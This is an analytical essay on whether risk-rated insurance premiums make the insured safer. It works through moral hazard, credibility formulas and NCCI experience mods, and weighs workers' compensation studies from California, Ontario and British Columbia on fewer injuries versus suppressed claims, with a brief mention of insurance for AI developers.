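# Whether risk-rated insurance premiums improve safety behavior

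## What insurance does to the incentive to be careful

In an insurance contract, one party pays a fixed sum, the premium, and the other promises to pay for a stated kind of loss if it occurs. A risk-rated premium varies with each insured party's estimated risk. To set it, an insurer may look at the party's past losses (experience rating), its precautions and conduct (practice rating), or both. Employers pay such premiums for cover against workplace injuries, drivers pay them for car insurance, and the operators of American nuclear plants pay them for cover against accidents. Several writers now propose something similar for the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

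Risk-rated premiums give a firm a reason to become safer, because a safer firm pays less. But insurance also reduces what the firm gains from preventing a loss, because someone else will pay for it. Economists and insurers call this moral hazard. Much of the argument over risk-rated premiums is about whether they only offset moral hazard or make people safer than they would have been without insurance.

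### What a premium pays for

The core of a premium is the expected loss, the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. The rest is the loading. The Casualty Actuarial Society (2014) writes the premium as the sum of losses, the cost of handling claims, the insurer's other expenses and its profit. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Premium Foundations* adds the cost of capital, the return that investors want for money the insurer must hold ready. Because of the loading, customers on average pay in more than they get back. Abraham (2015) explains in *Risk Aversion, Insurance Insurance, and the Limits of Regulation* that customers accept this because they prefer a small certain loss to the risk of a large one.

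Liability insurance pays what the insured legally owes to people it has harmed, and usually its legal defense costs as well. First-party insurance, such as fire insurance on one's own building, covers the insured's own losses. Few policies pay for everything. The insured pays the first part of a loss, called the deductible, and anything above the policy limit, which is the most the insurer will pay. If a firm with a $1 million deductible and a limit of $8 million above it faces a $10 million judgment, the firm pays the first million and the last, and the insurer pays the $8 million in between. The insurer may recover part of that from another company if it has bought reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Reinsurance lets an insurer take on risks that might otherwise ruin it, but it also leaves the insurer with less to lose from a careless customer, unless the reinsurer's price depends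 on how well the insurer picks and monitors its customers.

### A precaution that costs $60,000

Suppose a firm faces a 2% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm, for which it would be liable in full. A precaution costing $60,000 a year would cut the chance to 1%. The expected loss falls from $200,000 to $100,000, so the precaution is worth $40,000 a year more than it costs. Whether the firm buys it depends on who collects the $100,000. Leaving the loading aside, the sums look like this:

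| Firm | Yearly cost without the precaution | Yearly cost with it | Buys it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured and able to pay | $200,000 | $160,000 | Yes |
| Fully insured, flat premium | $200,000 | $260,000 | No |
| Fully insured, premium falls by $100,000 | $200,000 | $160,000 | Yes |

The firm in the middle row has a financial reason to skip the precaution, because spending $60,000 on it would save money only for the insurer. The insurer expects this and charges the full $200,000, so the firm ends up paying for the carelessness that insurance encourages. Both would prefer a deal in which the firm took the precaution and they shared the saving, but under a flat premium the firm has no financial reason to follow through.

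*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) states the general case algebraically. Let *x* be a firm's spending on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident given that spending, and *h* the harm. The cost to society is *x + p(x)h*. If the insurer can observe *x* and charges a premium of *p(x)h*, the firm's own cost is also *x + p(x)h*, so it chooses the level of care that minimizes the cost to society. If the premium is the same whatever *x* is, the firm does best by spending nothing on care.

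In Shavell's model, firms buy only partial cover when insurers cannot observe how careful they are, so they keep some of the risk and some of the incentive to be careful. In the example, the precaution lowers the chance of a loss by one percentage point, so a firm on a flat premium saves 1% of whatever part of the loss it has kept. To save $60,000, it must keep $6 million of the $10 million loss, which means giving up most of the protection it wanted. A premium that follows care is attractive because, in principle, it gives the firm both full cover and a full incentive.

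In practice, the result in the last row of the table is hard to achieve. The insurer has to verify the precaution for less than $40,000 a year, because that is the whole gain and a higher cost would leave nothing to share.

The insurer also has to know that the precaution works. It can learn little about this from the firm's own record, since a firm with a 2% yearly risk has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without a loss, and a firm with a 1% risk has a 90% chance. Actuaries call the weight they give to an insured's own record its credibility, and here it would be low. The insurer needs evidence from many similar firms, or an engineer's understanding of how accidents happen.

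The insurer then has to pass at least $60,000 of the $100,000 saving on to the firm, and competition between insurers may or may not make it do so. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, describe how competition often fails to do this in cyber insurance. Insurers there set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so a company that spends more on security may see little or no reduction in its premium.

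A delay in the discount also weakens the incentive. If the discount comes only after two years of good conduct, the firm loses $120,000 before it starts to gain $40,000 a year, and it breaks even at the end of year five. A firm that expects to change insurers and explain itself again to the next one may reasonably decide it isn't worth the effort. Insurers face a similar risk, since one may spend money studying a customer's plant and then lose the customer to a rival that matches the discount without paying for a study.

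Even when a premium does respond to risk, fewer claims do not necessarily mean fewer accidents. A firm whose premium depends on its claims can reduce them by taking precautions, or by settling small injuries quietly and discouraging people from reporting the rest. An insurer that offers a discount for precautions may also attract firms that took them years ago, so its claims fall even though no firm has changed its behavior. Only safer conduct prevents injuries, but less reporting and a safer mix of customers look much the same in an insurer's accounts.

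### Care and activity

A firm decides both how carefully to run each plant, which is its level of care, and how many plants to run, which is its level of activity. *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) illustrates the distinction with a driver, who can reduce the risk to pedestrians by taking more care on each trip or by making fewer trips.

Premiums can affect activity even when they don't depend on care. Suppose an insurer doesn't know what precautions each plant takes and charges every plant $200,000. Even a careful plant costs society $160,000 in precautions and expected harm, so a plant that would earn $130,000 before accident costs should not open, and the premium keeps it from opening. But the premium also deters a plant that would earn $180,000, which should open. The flat premium restrains activity too much because careful operators cannot get a lower rate.

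The incentive depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if its care fell below the standard that courts set, so a firm that takes the $60,000 precaution owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. It will open any plant that earns more than $60,000, even though victims bear the remaining $100,000 of expected harm. Neither the firm nor its liability insurer has a reason to count that harm, because the law does not make the firm pay for it and an insurer can pass on only the costs its customer is liable for.

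Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, emphasizes the activity effect. If insurers estimate total risk roughly correctly but cannot tell one AI system's risk from another's, premiums will still rise with the scale of deployment and so slow the industry somewhat. This seems correct, but it is a weaker claim than the one people usually make for risk-rated premiums, because premiums that don't distinguish between systems don't reward a developer for being safer than its rivals.

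### What insurers can do besides charge more

*Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2012) lists seven tools insurers use to influence safety, and risk-based pricing is one of them. Insurers also choose whom to cover, write conditions and exclusions into the contract, investigate claims, advise on preventing losses, pay for research and deal with public regulators. For example, a pollution insurer may send engineers to look at how a landfill was built, and American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests new models and publishes the ratings.

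These tools work differently from a price. An insurer that makes the $60,000 precaution a condition of cover gets it from every customer, including a firm with an old plant where the same measure would cost $140,000 and save $100,000. A $100,000 discount would have left that firm free to decline. But a condition is easier to set, because the insurer need only be confident that the measure is generally worthwhile, whereas a discount requires an estimate of how much it is worth.

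Another advantage of research and safety standards is that their benefits spread to other people. One example of such a benefit, from a Cato Institute article on insurers as substitutes for regulators, comes from Lojack, a transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. It also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, so owners left to themselves buy too few. An insurer that covers many of those cars gets more of the benefit, and insurers often take 20% off the premium for installing one.

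When accidents fall after insurers enter an industry, inspections or conditions of cover may have caused the decline, and the premium may have contributed little.

### Are insurers good regulators?

In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) make the fullest case for insurers as private regulators. They argue that insurers have data on thousands of accidents, know which precautions are worth their cost, and, unlike government inspectors, lose money when they are wrong. Once a customer has paid its premium, the insurer keeps the money saved by preventing losses. In the longer run, an insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, lower premiums and win business. Ben-Shahar and Logue conclude that insurance "can reduce and in some cases solve" the problem of moral hazard. They do not claim that insurers always outperform governments, and they concede that an insurer's interests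 sometimes differ from society's.

If the loading is 30% of expected losses, insurers collect $60,000 above expected losses from each firm in the example, but only $30,000 once every firm has adopted the precaution. A single insurer still gains by making its customers safer and undercutting its rivals, but insurers as a group may prefer that substantial risk remains. Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, argue that insurers sometimes act on that preference, for instance by lobbying, though other scholars dispute this.

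Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, both professors of insurance law, made a more basic objection in 2022. They accept that insurers fight moral hazard but deny that this amounts to regulation, because insurance itself creates the moral hazard. In their view, insurers who reduce it are only limiting the harm from insurance, and they face serious obstacles to reducing risk below what it would be without insurance.

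The table supports this. The firm with the risk-rated premium buys the precaution, but so does the firm with no insurance. Risk-rated pricing has only restored the incentive the insured firm had before it bought insurance.

Insurance improves safety only if it leads a firm to take a precaution it would have skipped when uninsured. An uninsured firm may skip a precaution because it has too few assets to pay for the harm, and so little reason to prevent it. It may not know that the precaution exists. Its managers may also underestimate the risk. If they believe it is a quarter of its true size, the precaution appears to save $25,000 a year and they turn it down, while an insurer with a better estimate would take $100,000 off their premium.

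Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm on balance when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard their cover creates. This is possible only where something had already distorted the insured's incentives, and whether insurers make the effort depends on the market. Trout expects the most effort where a few large customers buy high limits against catastrophic losses, partly because an insurer that could be ruined cannot wait for claims data to accumulate. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. Specialised insurers and mutuals, which their policyholders own, should do better than most. Clear and strict liability should also help, because where liability is unclear, an insurer may find it cheaper to reduce its losses with good lawyers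 than with safety engineers.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI risks, and so has a professional interest in the answer, although the research predates the job and the company did not fund it. More importantly, the framework is based mostly on economic theory, and Trout does not try to measure the effects it describes. Trout also sees the most promise in insuring catastrophic risks, which insurers tend to exclude or stop covering, and accepts that governments would probably have to make AI developers buy such cover.

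Even so, this is the most useful of the three positions because it shows where to look and how much a given study can settle. Most research on risk-rated premiums compares them with flat ones, and Abraham and Schwarcz could accept every favourable result of that kind without changing their position. Testing their view requires comparing insured firms or drivers with similar uninsured ones, which are hard to find where insurance is compulsory.

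## How a premium is adjusted to one insured's risk

Insurers usually put similar firms or drivers in one class, work out what the average member costs, and then raise or lower each member's premium. These steps are easiest to follow in American workers' compensation because states publish most of the numbers. This insurance pays the medical bills and part of the lost wages of people hurt at work.

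The Texas Department of Insurance's *Advisory Loss Costs*, in force since July 2026, put expected claims at $1.186 per $100 of payroll in carpentry and 2 cents in clerical work. Each insurer multiplies these figures by its own factor to cover its expenses and profit. At a factor of 1.5, a carpentry firm with an annual payroll of $1 million has a starting premium of $17,790. The insurer then adjusts this premium for the firm's past claims, and may adjust it again for the state of its workplace and management.

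A firm's premium also depends on its insurer. The Texas Department of Insurance also lists insurers' factors, and three companies in one group, Amerisure, use 1.050, 1.754 and 3.156. A group that sends riskier firms to its more expensive company is already roughly rating them by risk. Under the class rate alone, a firm can lower its premium by employing fewer carpenters but not by protecting them better.

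### How much weight a record deserves

Suppose that firms in a class average 0.5 claims a year and one of them has had no claims for three years. It may be safer than the others, or just lucky. Actuaries deal with this by mixing the two figures:

*Estimate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × class average*

Z is the credibility of the firm's record, from 0 to 1. A study note from the Society of Actuaries takes a driver whose own record suggests 0.60 accidents a year, in a class that averages 0.20, and puts the best estimate somewhere in between. The standard way to find out where is Bühlmann credibility, which Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* explains:

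*Z = n / (n + K)*

Here *n* is the number of years observed. *K* is the average year-to-year variance in one insured's results, which measures luck, divided by the variance of true risk between insureds. If every firm in a class had the same true risk, a good record could only be luck, and Z would be zero.

When claims occur independently at a steady average rate, the number per year follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. That makes K easy to work out:

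| | Common claims | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims a year | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Standard deviation between insureds | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| K | 0.5 / 0.25² = 8 | 0.001 / 0.001² = 1,000 |
| Years observed | 3 | 5 |
| Z | 3 / 11 = 27% | 5 / 1,005 = 0.5% |
| Estimate after a clean record | 0.36 | 0.000995 |

Three years without a claim justify a 27% discount on the part of the premium that covers common claims. For the part that covers a catastrophe, five years without one justify a discount of only 0.5%, and a firm would need 375 such years to earn 27%. A catastrophe during the five years would be much more informative, doubling the estimated catastrophe rate to about 0.002, but the insurer would get this information only after the harm had happened.

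These results depend on how much insureds differ in risk. If 1% of firms averaged one catastrophe every ten years and the rest never had any, the class average would still be 0.001, but K would be about 10 and five years of a firm's record would get a weight of a third. A clean record is almost no evidence about a firm's risk of a rare catastrophe unless the insurer has reason to suspect that its class contains a few firms that dangerous.

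### The workers' compensation formula

Most American states use an experience rating plan run by the National Council on Compensation Insurance, or NCCI, which collects claims data from insurers. It compares an employer's losses over about three years with those expected of an average employer in the same line of work. The result is the experience modification, or mod, by which the insurer multiplies the premium:

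*Mod = (Ap + W·Ae + (1 − W)·Ee + B) / (E + B)*

- *Ap*, actual primary losses, is the part of each claim below a threshold called the split point, added up over all claims. The split point in Texas is $16,000.
- *Ae*, actual excess losses, is the part of each claim above the split point, up to a cap. The Texas cap is $113,500 per claim.
- *E* is the total loss expected of an average employer with the same payroll, and *Ee* is the excess part of it.
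- *W* is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the employer's own excess losses receive. The expected figure gets the remaining weight.
- *B*, the ballast, is an amount added to the top and bottom of the fraction to keep the mod close to 1.

Evans (2015), in *The Recent Review and Changes to the ... Individual Risk Experience Rating Plan*, also writes the formula in terms of credibility. Primary losses get a credibility of E/(E + B), which has the same form as n/(n + K), with expected losses E in place of years n and the ballast B in place of K. Excess losses get W times that credibility.

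The Texas values illustrate this for two carpentry firms that each have one $50,000 claim. The premiums are calculated assuming an insurer's factor of 1.5 and a steady payroll.

| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll per year | $1 million | $100 million |
| Yearly premium before the mod | $17,790 | $1,779,000 |
| Expected losses over three years (E) | $20,970 | $2,097,000 |
| Weight on excess losses (W) | 0.14 | 0.65 |
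| Ballast (B) | $32,430 | $138,180 |
| Credibility of primary losses | 39% | 94% |
| Rise in the mod from the claim | 0.389 | 0.017 |
| Extra premium over three years | $20,700 | $91,000 |

For the small firm, the first $16,000 of the claim counts in full and the other $34,000 counts at 14%, for a total of $20,760. Dividing that by E + B, or $53,400, gives 0.389, which raises the firm's mod from 0.82 without any claims to 1.21.

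The small firm therefore pays back about 40% of what its claim cost, while the large firm pays back far more than the full cost. The large firm's payment is so high partly because the formula leaves out some losses, such as the part of a claim above the cap, and gives the dollars it does count extra weight to make up for them. The insurer's factor then adds its expenses. On these numbers, a large employer has a much stronger financial reason to prevent injuries than a small one.

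### Why ten small claims cost more than one large one

If each firm had ten claims of $5,000 instead of one of $50,000, all of the money would fall below the split point. The small firm would pay an extra $50,000 over three years instead of $20,700, and the large firm $119,000 instead of $91,000.

NCCI's *ABCs of Experience Rating* explains that the cost of an accident often depends on chance. An accident that kills a worker in their 20s with a spouse and three children costs an insurer much more than the same accident to a worker in their 50s with no dependents, although the workplace was equally dangerous. The number of accidents is a better guide to the future, because an employer with ten small claims has had ten accidents that could have been serious.

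NCCI's formula is built to predict next year's losses, so a single huge loss should have little effect on the premium. But the cap also weakens the incentive to prevent disasters. Because of it, a $1 million claim adds only about $30,000 to the small firm's premiums, less than one and a half times what the $50,000 claim adds. To deter harm efficiently, the premium would have to rise with the size of the harm.

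The mod predicts an employer's later losses well. To test this, NCCI sorts employers by their mods into five equal groups and compares each group's later losses as a share of premiums. If the mod works, these ratios differ between groups before premiums are adjusted by the mod and are similar afterwards. In Evans's figures for policies from 2006, the mod removed about 92% of the variance between the groups, even though the split point was then only $5,000 and had fallen behind the rising cost of claims, which is why NCCI later raised it. But the test uses only reported claims, so the mod would score just as well if some employers hid injuries year after year.

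NCCI tries to make hiding injuries less attractive. In most states, it counts only 30% of a claim that covers treatment but no lost wages. A $5,000 claim of this kind therefore adds about $1,500 to the small firm's premiums and $3,600 to the large firm's. Without the reduction, it would add about $12,000 for the large firm and about $5,000 for the small one, which would do no worse by paying the doctor itself and reporting nothing. But the reduction doesn't apply if the claim includes lost wages, so the same $5,000 claim then adds more than three times as much. An employer can avoid that increase by finding an injured worker lighter duties, or by pressing the worker not to claim.

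Accidents affect an employer's premium after a delay. The premium for a policy starting in January 2021 typically reflects policies that began in 2017, 2018 and 2019, so an accident in 2019 raises premiums from 2021 to 2023. An employer usually keeps its record, good or bad, when it changes insurers, because NCCI calculates the mod for whichever insurer writes the policy. If someone buys the business, the record generally passes to the new owner.

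### Scoring precautions instead of losses

Practice rating can adjust a premium before the insured has made any claims. Insurers of businesses call it schedule rating, because the insurer gives a credit or a surcharge (a "debit") for each feature on a schedule. Pennsylvania's rating bureau, PCRB, publishes a plan that any workers' compensation insurer in the state can use. PCRB's *Schedule Rating Plan* allows up to 10% either way for the maintenance and operation of the workplace and for the qualifications of employees. It also allows a credit of up to 5% each for safety equipment, unusually good safety programs and management's cooperation with the insurer. The overall limit is 25% in either direction, and the insurer applies the total after the mod.

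Suppose a firm's premium after the experience mod is $20,000. The insurer takes 5% off for machine guards and 5% off for the firm's safety program, but adds 3% because many of its workers are inexperienced. The net credit is 7%, so the firm pays $18,600. The guards save the firm $1,000 a year, which may or may not cover their cost.

In New York, the features that count include protective equipment, documented training, accident investigations and how well the safety committee works. NYCIRB's *Schedule Rating Program Report 2022* (2022) lists maximum credits as low as 2% for a group of these features. Most Texas insurers have filed for credits and debits of up to 40%, more than twice the 18% that the small carpentry firm earns for a clean record, so practice rating can in principle be the stronger incentive.

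How well schedule rating works depends on whether the credits go to safer firms. PCRB's *Schedule Rating 2025 Analysis of Experience* (2025) tested this on policies from 2006 to 2022 by calculating what credit would have given employers that received credits the same ratio of losses to premiums as employers outside the plan. The average credit was 24%, but based on later losses it should have been about 1%, and in recent years it should have been a surcharge. The debits were much more accurate, with both the actual figure and the one based on later losses at roughly 20% to 25%.

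PCRB concludes that insurers mostly knew which firms deserved credits and which deserved debits, but were too generous with the credits. That seems fair but incomplete. The two groups did differ in risk, by roughly half as much as they differed in price, but a 24% discount for firms with about average losses looks more like a way to win customers than a reward for safety. PCRB itself praises the plan for giving insurers "pricing flexibility".

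Delaware's rules recognize that insurers give schedule credits for competitive reasons as well as for safety. Employers there can earn a separate discount through a state workplace safety program, and an insurer may then reduce any schedule credit it had given for safety. Under the Delaware Administrative Code's *Effect upon Mutual Rates and Schedule Rating Credits*, the insurer may not withdraw a credit given for "competitive" reasons. An employer that qualifies for the state discount may therefore lose part of a schedule credit it earned through safety, but not one it obtained by bargaining.

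Practice rating can also fail when insurers are trying to reward safety. Suppose firms with a written training program have 10% fewer injuries, mainly because careful managers tend to write one, and an insurer offers those firms 5% off. A careless firm with a $20,000 premium can buy a ready-made manual for $300, save $1,000 a year and change nothing else. No one has lied to the insurer, but a manual is now a less reliable sign of safety because the discount gives careless firms a reason to buy one. Measures that directly prevent accidents, such as a guard on a saw, are more reliable signs, although a firm can fit the guard for the inspection and take it off afterwards.

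An insurer can correct mistakes like these only if it sees enough losses. Workplace injuries are common enough that PCRB could tell the credits were too large, but its analysis still drew on 17 years of policies. For rare catastrophes, a clean record carries little weight, so an insurer must rely on practice rating, yet it may wait decades for the losses that would show whether it scored the right practices. Nuclear insurers, which base part of their price on inspections, face this problem.

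## Workers' compensation: fewer injuries or fewer reported claims

Workers' compensation is the best-studied use of risk-rated premiums because workplace injuries are common, insurers keep records of them, and many employers have an experience mod, which adjusts their premium for past claims, while similar employers pay only the class rate for their type of work. Since most employers must buy coverage, researchers compare stronger experience rating with weaker or none, rather than insured employers with uninsured ones.

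Most of these studies count claims, which fall when fewer workers get hurt but also when fewer of them report it.

Two reviews have graded this research by the number of studies, their quality and how well they agree. The grades reflect confidence in the evidence, not the size of the effect. *Systematic review of the prevention incentives of insurance and regulatory mechanisms* (2007) found moderate evidence that stronger experience rating reduces injuries. It also found strong evidence that firms have fewer injuries after a safety regulator penalizes them, but limited to mixed evidence that penalties deter other firms. *Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating* (Tompa, Cullen and McLeod, 2012) again rated the evidence on experience rating as moderate. Six studies supported a link between introducing experience rating and fewer injuries, and seven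 supported a link between stronger rating and fewer and less severe injuries.

In *A critical review of literature on experience rating in workers' compensation systems*, Mansfield, MacEachen and colleagues (2012) were less impressed, objecting that many studies drew large conclusions from crude proxies for experience rating, such as firm size. A large employer's own record gets more weight in its premium, so Ruser (1985), for example, predicted in *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries* that higher benefits would affect injury rates less in large firms. But large firms also differ from small ones in their equipment, managers and unions. In a presentation of the review, Mansfield (2012) added that many of the studies cannot distinguish a real fall in injuries from better claims management. If so, further studies of the same kind could raise the grade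 to "strong" without establishing whether employers had prevented injuries or managed claims better.

### Employers just above the threshold

A better method is to compare employers of almost the same size, only some of which have a mod. In California, an employer gets one when its expected losses pass a threshold, which in the early 2010s corresponded to a premium of about $8,000 a year. *Experience Rating Workers' Compensation Insurance* (Neuhauser, Mendeloff and Seabury 2012) compared employers that had just received their first mod with employers that stayed below the threshold, using only those with premiums within 30% of it. A California state commission paid for the study, which was done for RAND, a research organization.

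The first mod makes a large difference for an employer of this size. Neuhauser and colleagues calculated that one $10,000 claim raised a rated employer's later premium by about 15.6%, and an unrated employer's by about 0.5%. Insurers could adjust unrated employers' premiums by giving credits and debits or by moving them to a more expensive company in the same group, but they hardly did. Jones (2012) reported in *Study Finds X-Mods Improve Safety* that Neuhauser also doubted insurers would lower the threshold unless regulators or legislators made them.

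In preliminary results, experience rating had reduced newly rated employers' claims or claim costs by 8% to 16% by the third year, depending on the statistical model. The finished study estimated that losses fell 6% to 9%, according to WorkCompCentral, a trade news service. The commission later recommended extending experience rating to more small businesses.

In *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison for the Workers' Compensation Insurance Rating Bureau of California, which administers the state's rating plan. They followed 5,309 newly rated employers and 2,644 unrated ones of similar size, using policies from 2008 to 2019. The newly rated employers' claims per dollar of payroll fell by 17% relative to the unrated group in the first year, and the gap lasted through the third.

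The 17% is among the bureau's key findings, but it isn't statistically significant. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a 41% fall to a 17% rise. In the first year, the claim rate of newly rated employers hardly changed in the bureau's model, and the difference arose because the rate among unrated employers rose by about 20%. Most employers this small had no claims during the four years of the comparison, so a few accidents could change the result substantially. The RAND team had about 380,000 observations, and its 6% to 9% is the better estimate. The bureau's result is consistent with that range but adds little support to it.

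Both studies may underestimate the effect. An accident in the year before an employer's first mod will count toward its later mods, so an employer that understands the formula has a reason to become more careful before the point from which either study measures a change. On the other hand, employers usually cross the threshold because they are growing, and growth may bring other changes that affect injuries.

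### When a mod rises above 1

Zhang and colleagues had more data for a second comparison, between 14,757 California employers whose mod had risen from below 1 to above 1, usually a change from a discount to a surcharge, and about 226,000 other rated employers. The first group's mod had risen by 34 percentage points on average. Their claim rate fell relative to that of the other employers, by 3% in the first year and by 8% by the third (95% confidence interval about 3% to 12%).

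In a comparison like this, a return to ordinary luck can easily look like an improvement in safety. A bad year raises an employer's mod, and an ordinary year usually follows no matter what the employer does. In the bureau's data, the first group had 200 claims per $100 million of payroll in the bad year and 121 in the next. Zhang and colleagues therefore used that next year as their baseline, since most of the bad luck had passed by then.

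This removes most of the problem, but perhaps not all of it. Some bad years have causes that fade slowly, such as a batch of new workers or a poor supervisor who eventually leaves. The employers' claim rate in the starting year was still about 40% higher than the others', and part of the later fall might have happened anyway. One check would be whether a discount made employers careless when their mod fell below 1, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

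It is also unclear how much of the response was due to the premium. Under a formula like NCCI's, the next claim adds as many points to a mod of 1.05 as to one of 0.95, so crossing 1 does not make another injury more expensive, though it does draw attention to the firm's record. In construction, some customers accept bids only from contractors whose mod is below a certain level, and state safety inspectors may visit those with a mod of 1.25 or more. Construction firms had the largest fall, 15% by the third year. In manufacturing and hospitality, the other two industries that the bureau reported separately, the falls were about 5% and not statistically significant. Perhaps the mod improves safety in construction as much by informing customers and inspectors as by changing the price of insurance. But a contractor that could lose work over its mod also has more reason to hide an injury.

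Employers in the middle third by size responded most. Their claims fell 8% on average over the three years, compared with 5% for the largest third and 2% for the smallest. This is a poor test of whether stronger incentives work better, because the "large" group started at a payroll of $880,000. It would have included the carpentry firm with a $1 million payroll, whose mod gave little weight to its own record.

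### What the cost per claim can reveal

The simplest alternative explanation is claim suppression, in which an employer pressures or induces workers not to report injuries or file claims. Employers have a strong motive to do this. Neuhauser and colleagues calculated that for a California employer at the threshold, one $3,700 claim would add $12,000 to premiums over three years.

An employer that suppresses claims should suppress the small ones, because a large claim is hard to hide and costs more than a small employer could gain by hiding it. The remaining claims would then cost more on average. In their preliminary results, Neuhauser and colleagues found no change in the cost per claim, and concluded that experience rating had made workplaces safer.

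The argument is a good one, but it works only if nothing else affects the cost of claims. Suppose a group of employers starts with 80 small claims and 20 large ones:

| | Small claims | Large claims | Total cost | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 at $1,000 | 20 at $20,000 | $480,000 | $4,800 |
| A tenth fewer injuries of each kind | 72 at $1,000 | 18 at $20,000 | $432,000 | $4,800 |
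| Ten small injuries hidden | 70 at $1,000 | 20 at $20,000 | $470,000 | $5,222 |
| Ten small injuries hidden, badly hurt workers back sooner | 70 at $1,000 | 20 at $18,100 | $432,000 | $4,800 |

The third row shows the rise in average claim cost that the RAND team looked for and did not find. In the last row, employers hide the same ten injuries but also bring badly hurt workers back to light duties a little earlier, which cuts the cost of each large claim by 9.5%. The number of claims, their total cost and their average cost are then the same as if a tenth of the injuries had never happened. An unchanged average therefore rules out suppression alone, but not suppression combined with closer management of expensive claims.

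Safety measures may also change the average cost per claim. If employers mainly prevented serious accidents, the average would fall, and suppression of some low-cost claims could raise it to its original level. Separating these possibilities would require better evidence than an average.

### Injuries that change category

Evidence from Ontario makes the last row of the table more plausible. *Financial incentives in workers' compensation* (Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) covers every firm in the province's main experience rating program from 1998 to 2007. Firms with stronger rating had fewer claims for lost working time but more claims without lost time, and there was no significant link between the strength of rating and the total number of claims. Stronger rating was also associated with signs of cost management. Tompa and colleagues concluded that the program mainly encouraged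 employers to limit disability after an injury and did less to prevent injuries.

In Ontario, experience rating seems to have moved injuries from the lost-time category to the no-lost-time category. If it had mostly prevented accidents, the total across both should have fallen. Some of this shift is good for workers. An employer that finds desk work for a roofer with a sprained ankle keeps the roofer in a job and on full pay, and the claim accurately shows no lost time. But the record looks the same if the roofer spends the week at home while the employer keeps paying wages and reports that no one missed work.

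Zhang and colleagues did little to test for suppression in California, but they defend their results by pointing out that lost-time claims fell by 11% by the third year, compared with 8% for all claims, and that employers find these serious claims harder to hide. Serious claims are harder to hide altogether, but employers could produce the same pattern by turning some lost-time claims into medical-only ones. Reclassifying claims would not reduce the total, however, so the 8% fall means that either workers had fewer injuries or they reported fewer of them.

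### How many injuries go unclaimed

*Estimates of the Nature and Extent of Claim Suppression* (Saunders, Cardoso and O'Grady 2020) is the most detailed recent study of unreported injuries, and it covers British Columbia. It treats claim suppression as one cause of under-claiming, which is any case where a worker appears to be entitled to a benefit but does not claim it or drops the claim. WorkSafeBC, which runs workers' compensation in the province, funded the research.

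Saunders and colleagues surveyed 699 people online who said they had had a work injury or illness in the previous three years. About 404 had lost two or more days of work, and 53.7% of those had not claimed for it. Of those who had not claimed, 40.1% said they did not know that they were entitled to benefits or how to apply, 35.9% thought it wasn't worth the time, and only 14.3% (31 people) cited pressure, including from colleagues.

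The study estimates that 3.7% to 13.0% of everyone surveyed experienced claim suppression, depending on the definition. The low figure counts people who lost two or more days of work and did not claim because their employer pressured them or they feared getting into trouble. The high figure counts anyone whose employer asked them not to report lost time or threatened them over it, whether or not they claimed. Saunders and colleagues think the true rate is nearer the low end. About a third of the workers who described such behavior also said their employer had helped them file, which suggests supervisors sometimes applied the pressure without the firm's approval.

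Some employers create the pressure indirectly, by paying a bonus to the whole team when no one reports an injury. A worker with a sprained wrist may keep quiet for the sake of colleagues, without being told to. Workers described a scheme to reward accident-free work at 40.7% of the employers they accused of suppression and at 6.4% of the rest.

The California studies could still be right even if many injuries go unclaimed. If half of all injuries went unclaimed at both rated and unrated employers, claims would still fall by the same percentage as injuries. The results would be wrong only if experience rating made workers less likely to claim for an injury. The British Columbia survey cannot show whether this happens, because it did not compare workers at employers with strong and weak rating.

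The survey shows that suppression is common enough to matter. About 187 of the workers who lost two or more days filed claims. Without pressure there might have been 218 claims, in which case suppression would have removed about 14% of them. An increase in suppression of a little more than half that size could account for the whole 8% fall in California. The survey may exaggerate the problem because it oversampled groups more likely to experience it. Even so, the California estimates seem more likely to overstate the improvement in safety than to understate it.

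Claim files produced similar evidence to the survey. Among 1,043 accepted claims recorded as involving no lost time, between 4.1% and 12.1% contained signs that the worker had missed work. Some had a doctor's estimate of more than six days before a return to work, and others had the worker's own statement. Saunders and colleagues stress that such signs are not proof, since a doctor might not know that the employer had offered lighter duties. Of 150 employers surveyed, 26.7% believed that firms in their industry report lost-time injuries as involving no lost time "all the time or almost all the time".

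### The dispute over enforcement

In 2025, Paul Petrie, a former vice-chair of British Columbia's Workers' Compensation Appeal Tribunal, called for the province to end experience rating. Petrie blames it for widespread claim suppression and says that WorkSafeBC has barely enforced the law against it. *WorkSafeBC's Failures 'a Major Embarrassment,' Says Report* (MacLeod, 2025) gives the figures Petrie obtained through freedom of information requests. From 2018 to 2021, WorkSafeBC carried out 927 investigations of employers accused of discouraging reports, and four led to penalties. In 2024, it decided 20,264 claims for which the employer had filed no injury report, and investigated no employer for the omission.

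WorkSafeBC replied that it had set up a dedicated team in 2024, which carried out 60 investigations in its first year. The investigations led to ten warning letters and four penalties totaling about 27,000 Canadian dollars. This is not much of a deterrent compared with the $12,000 that one small claim could cost a California employer.

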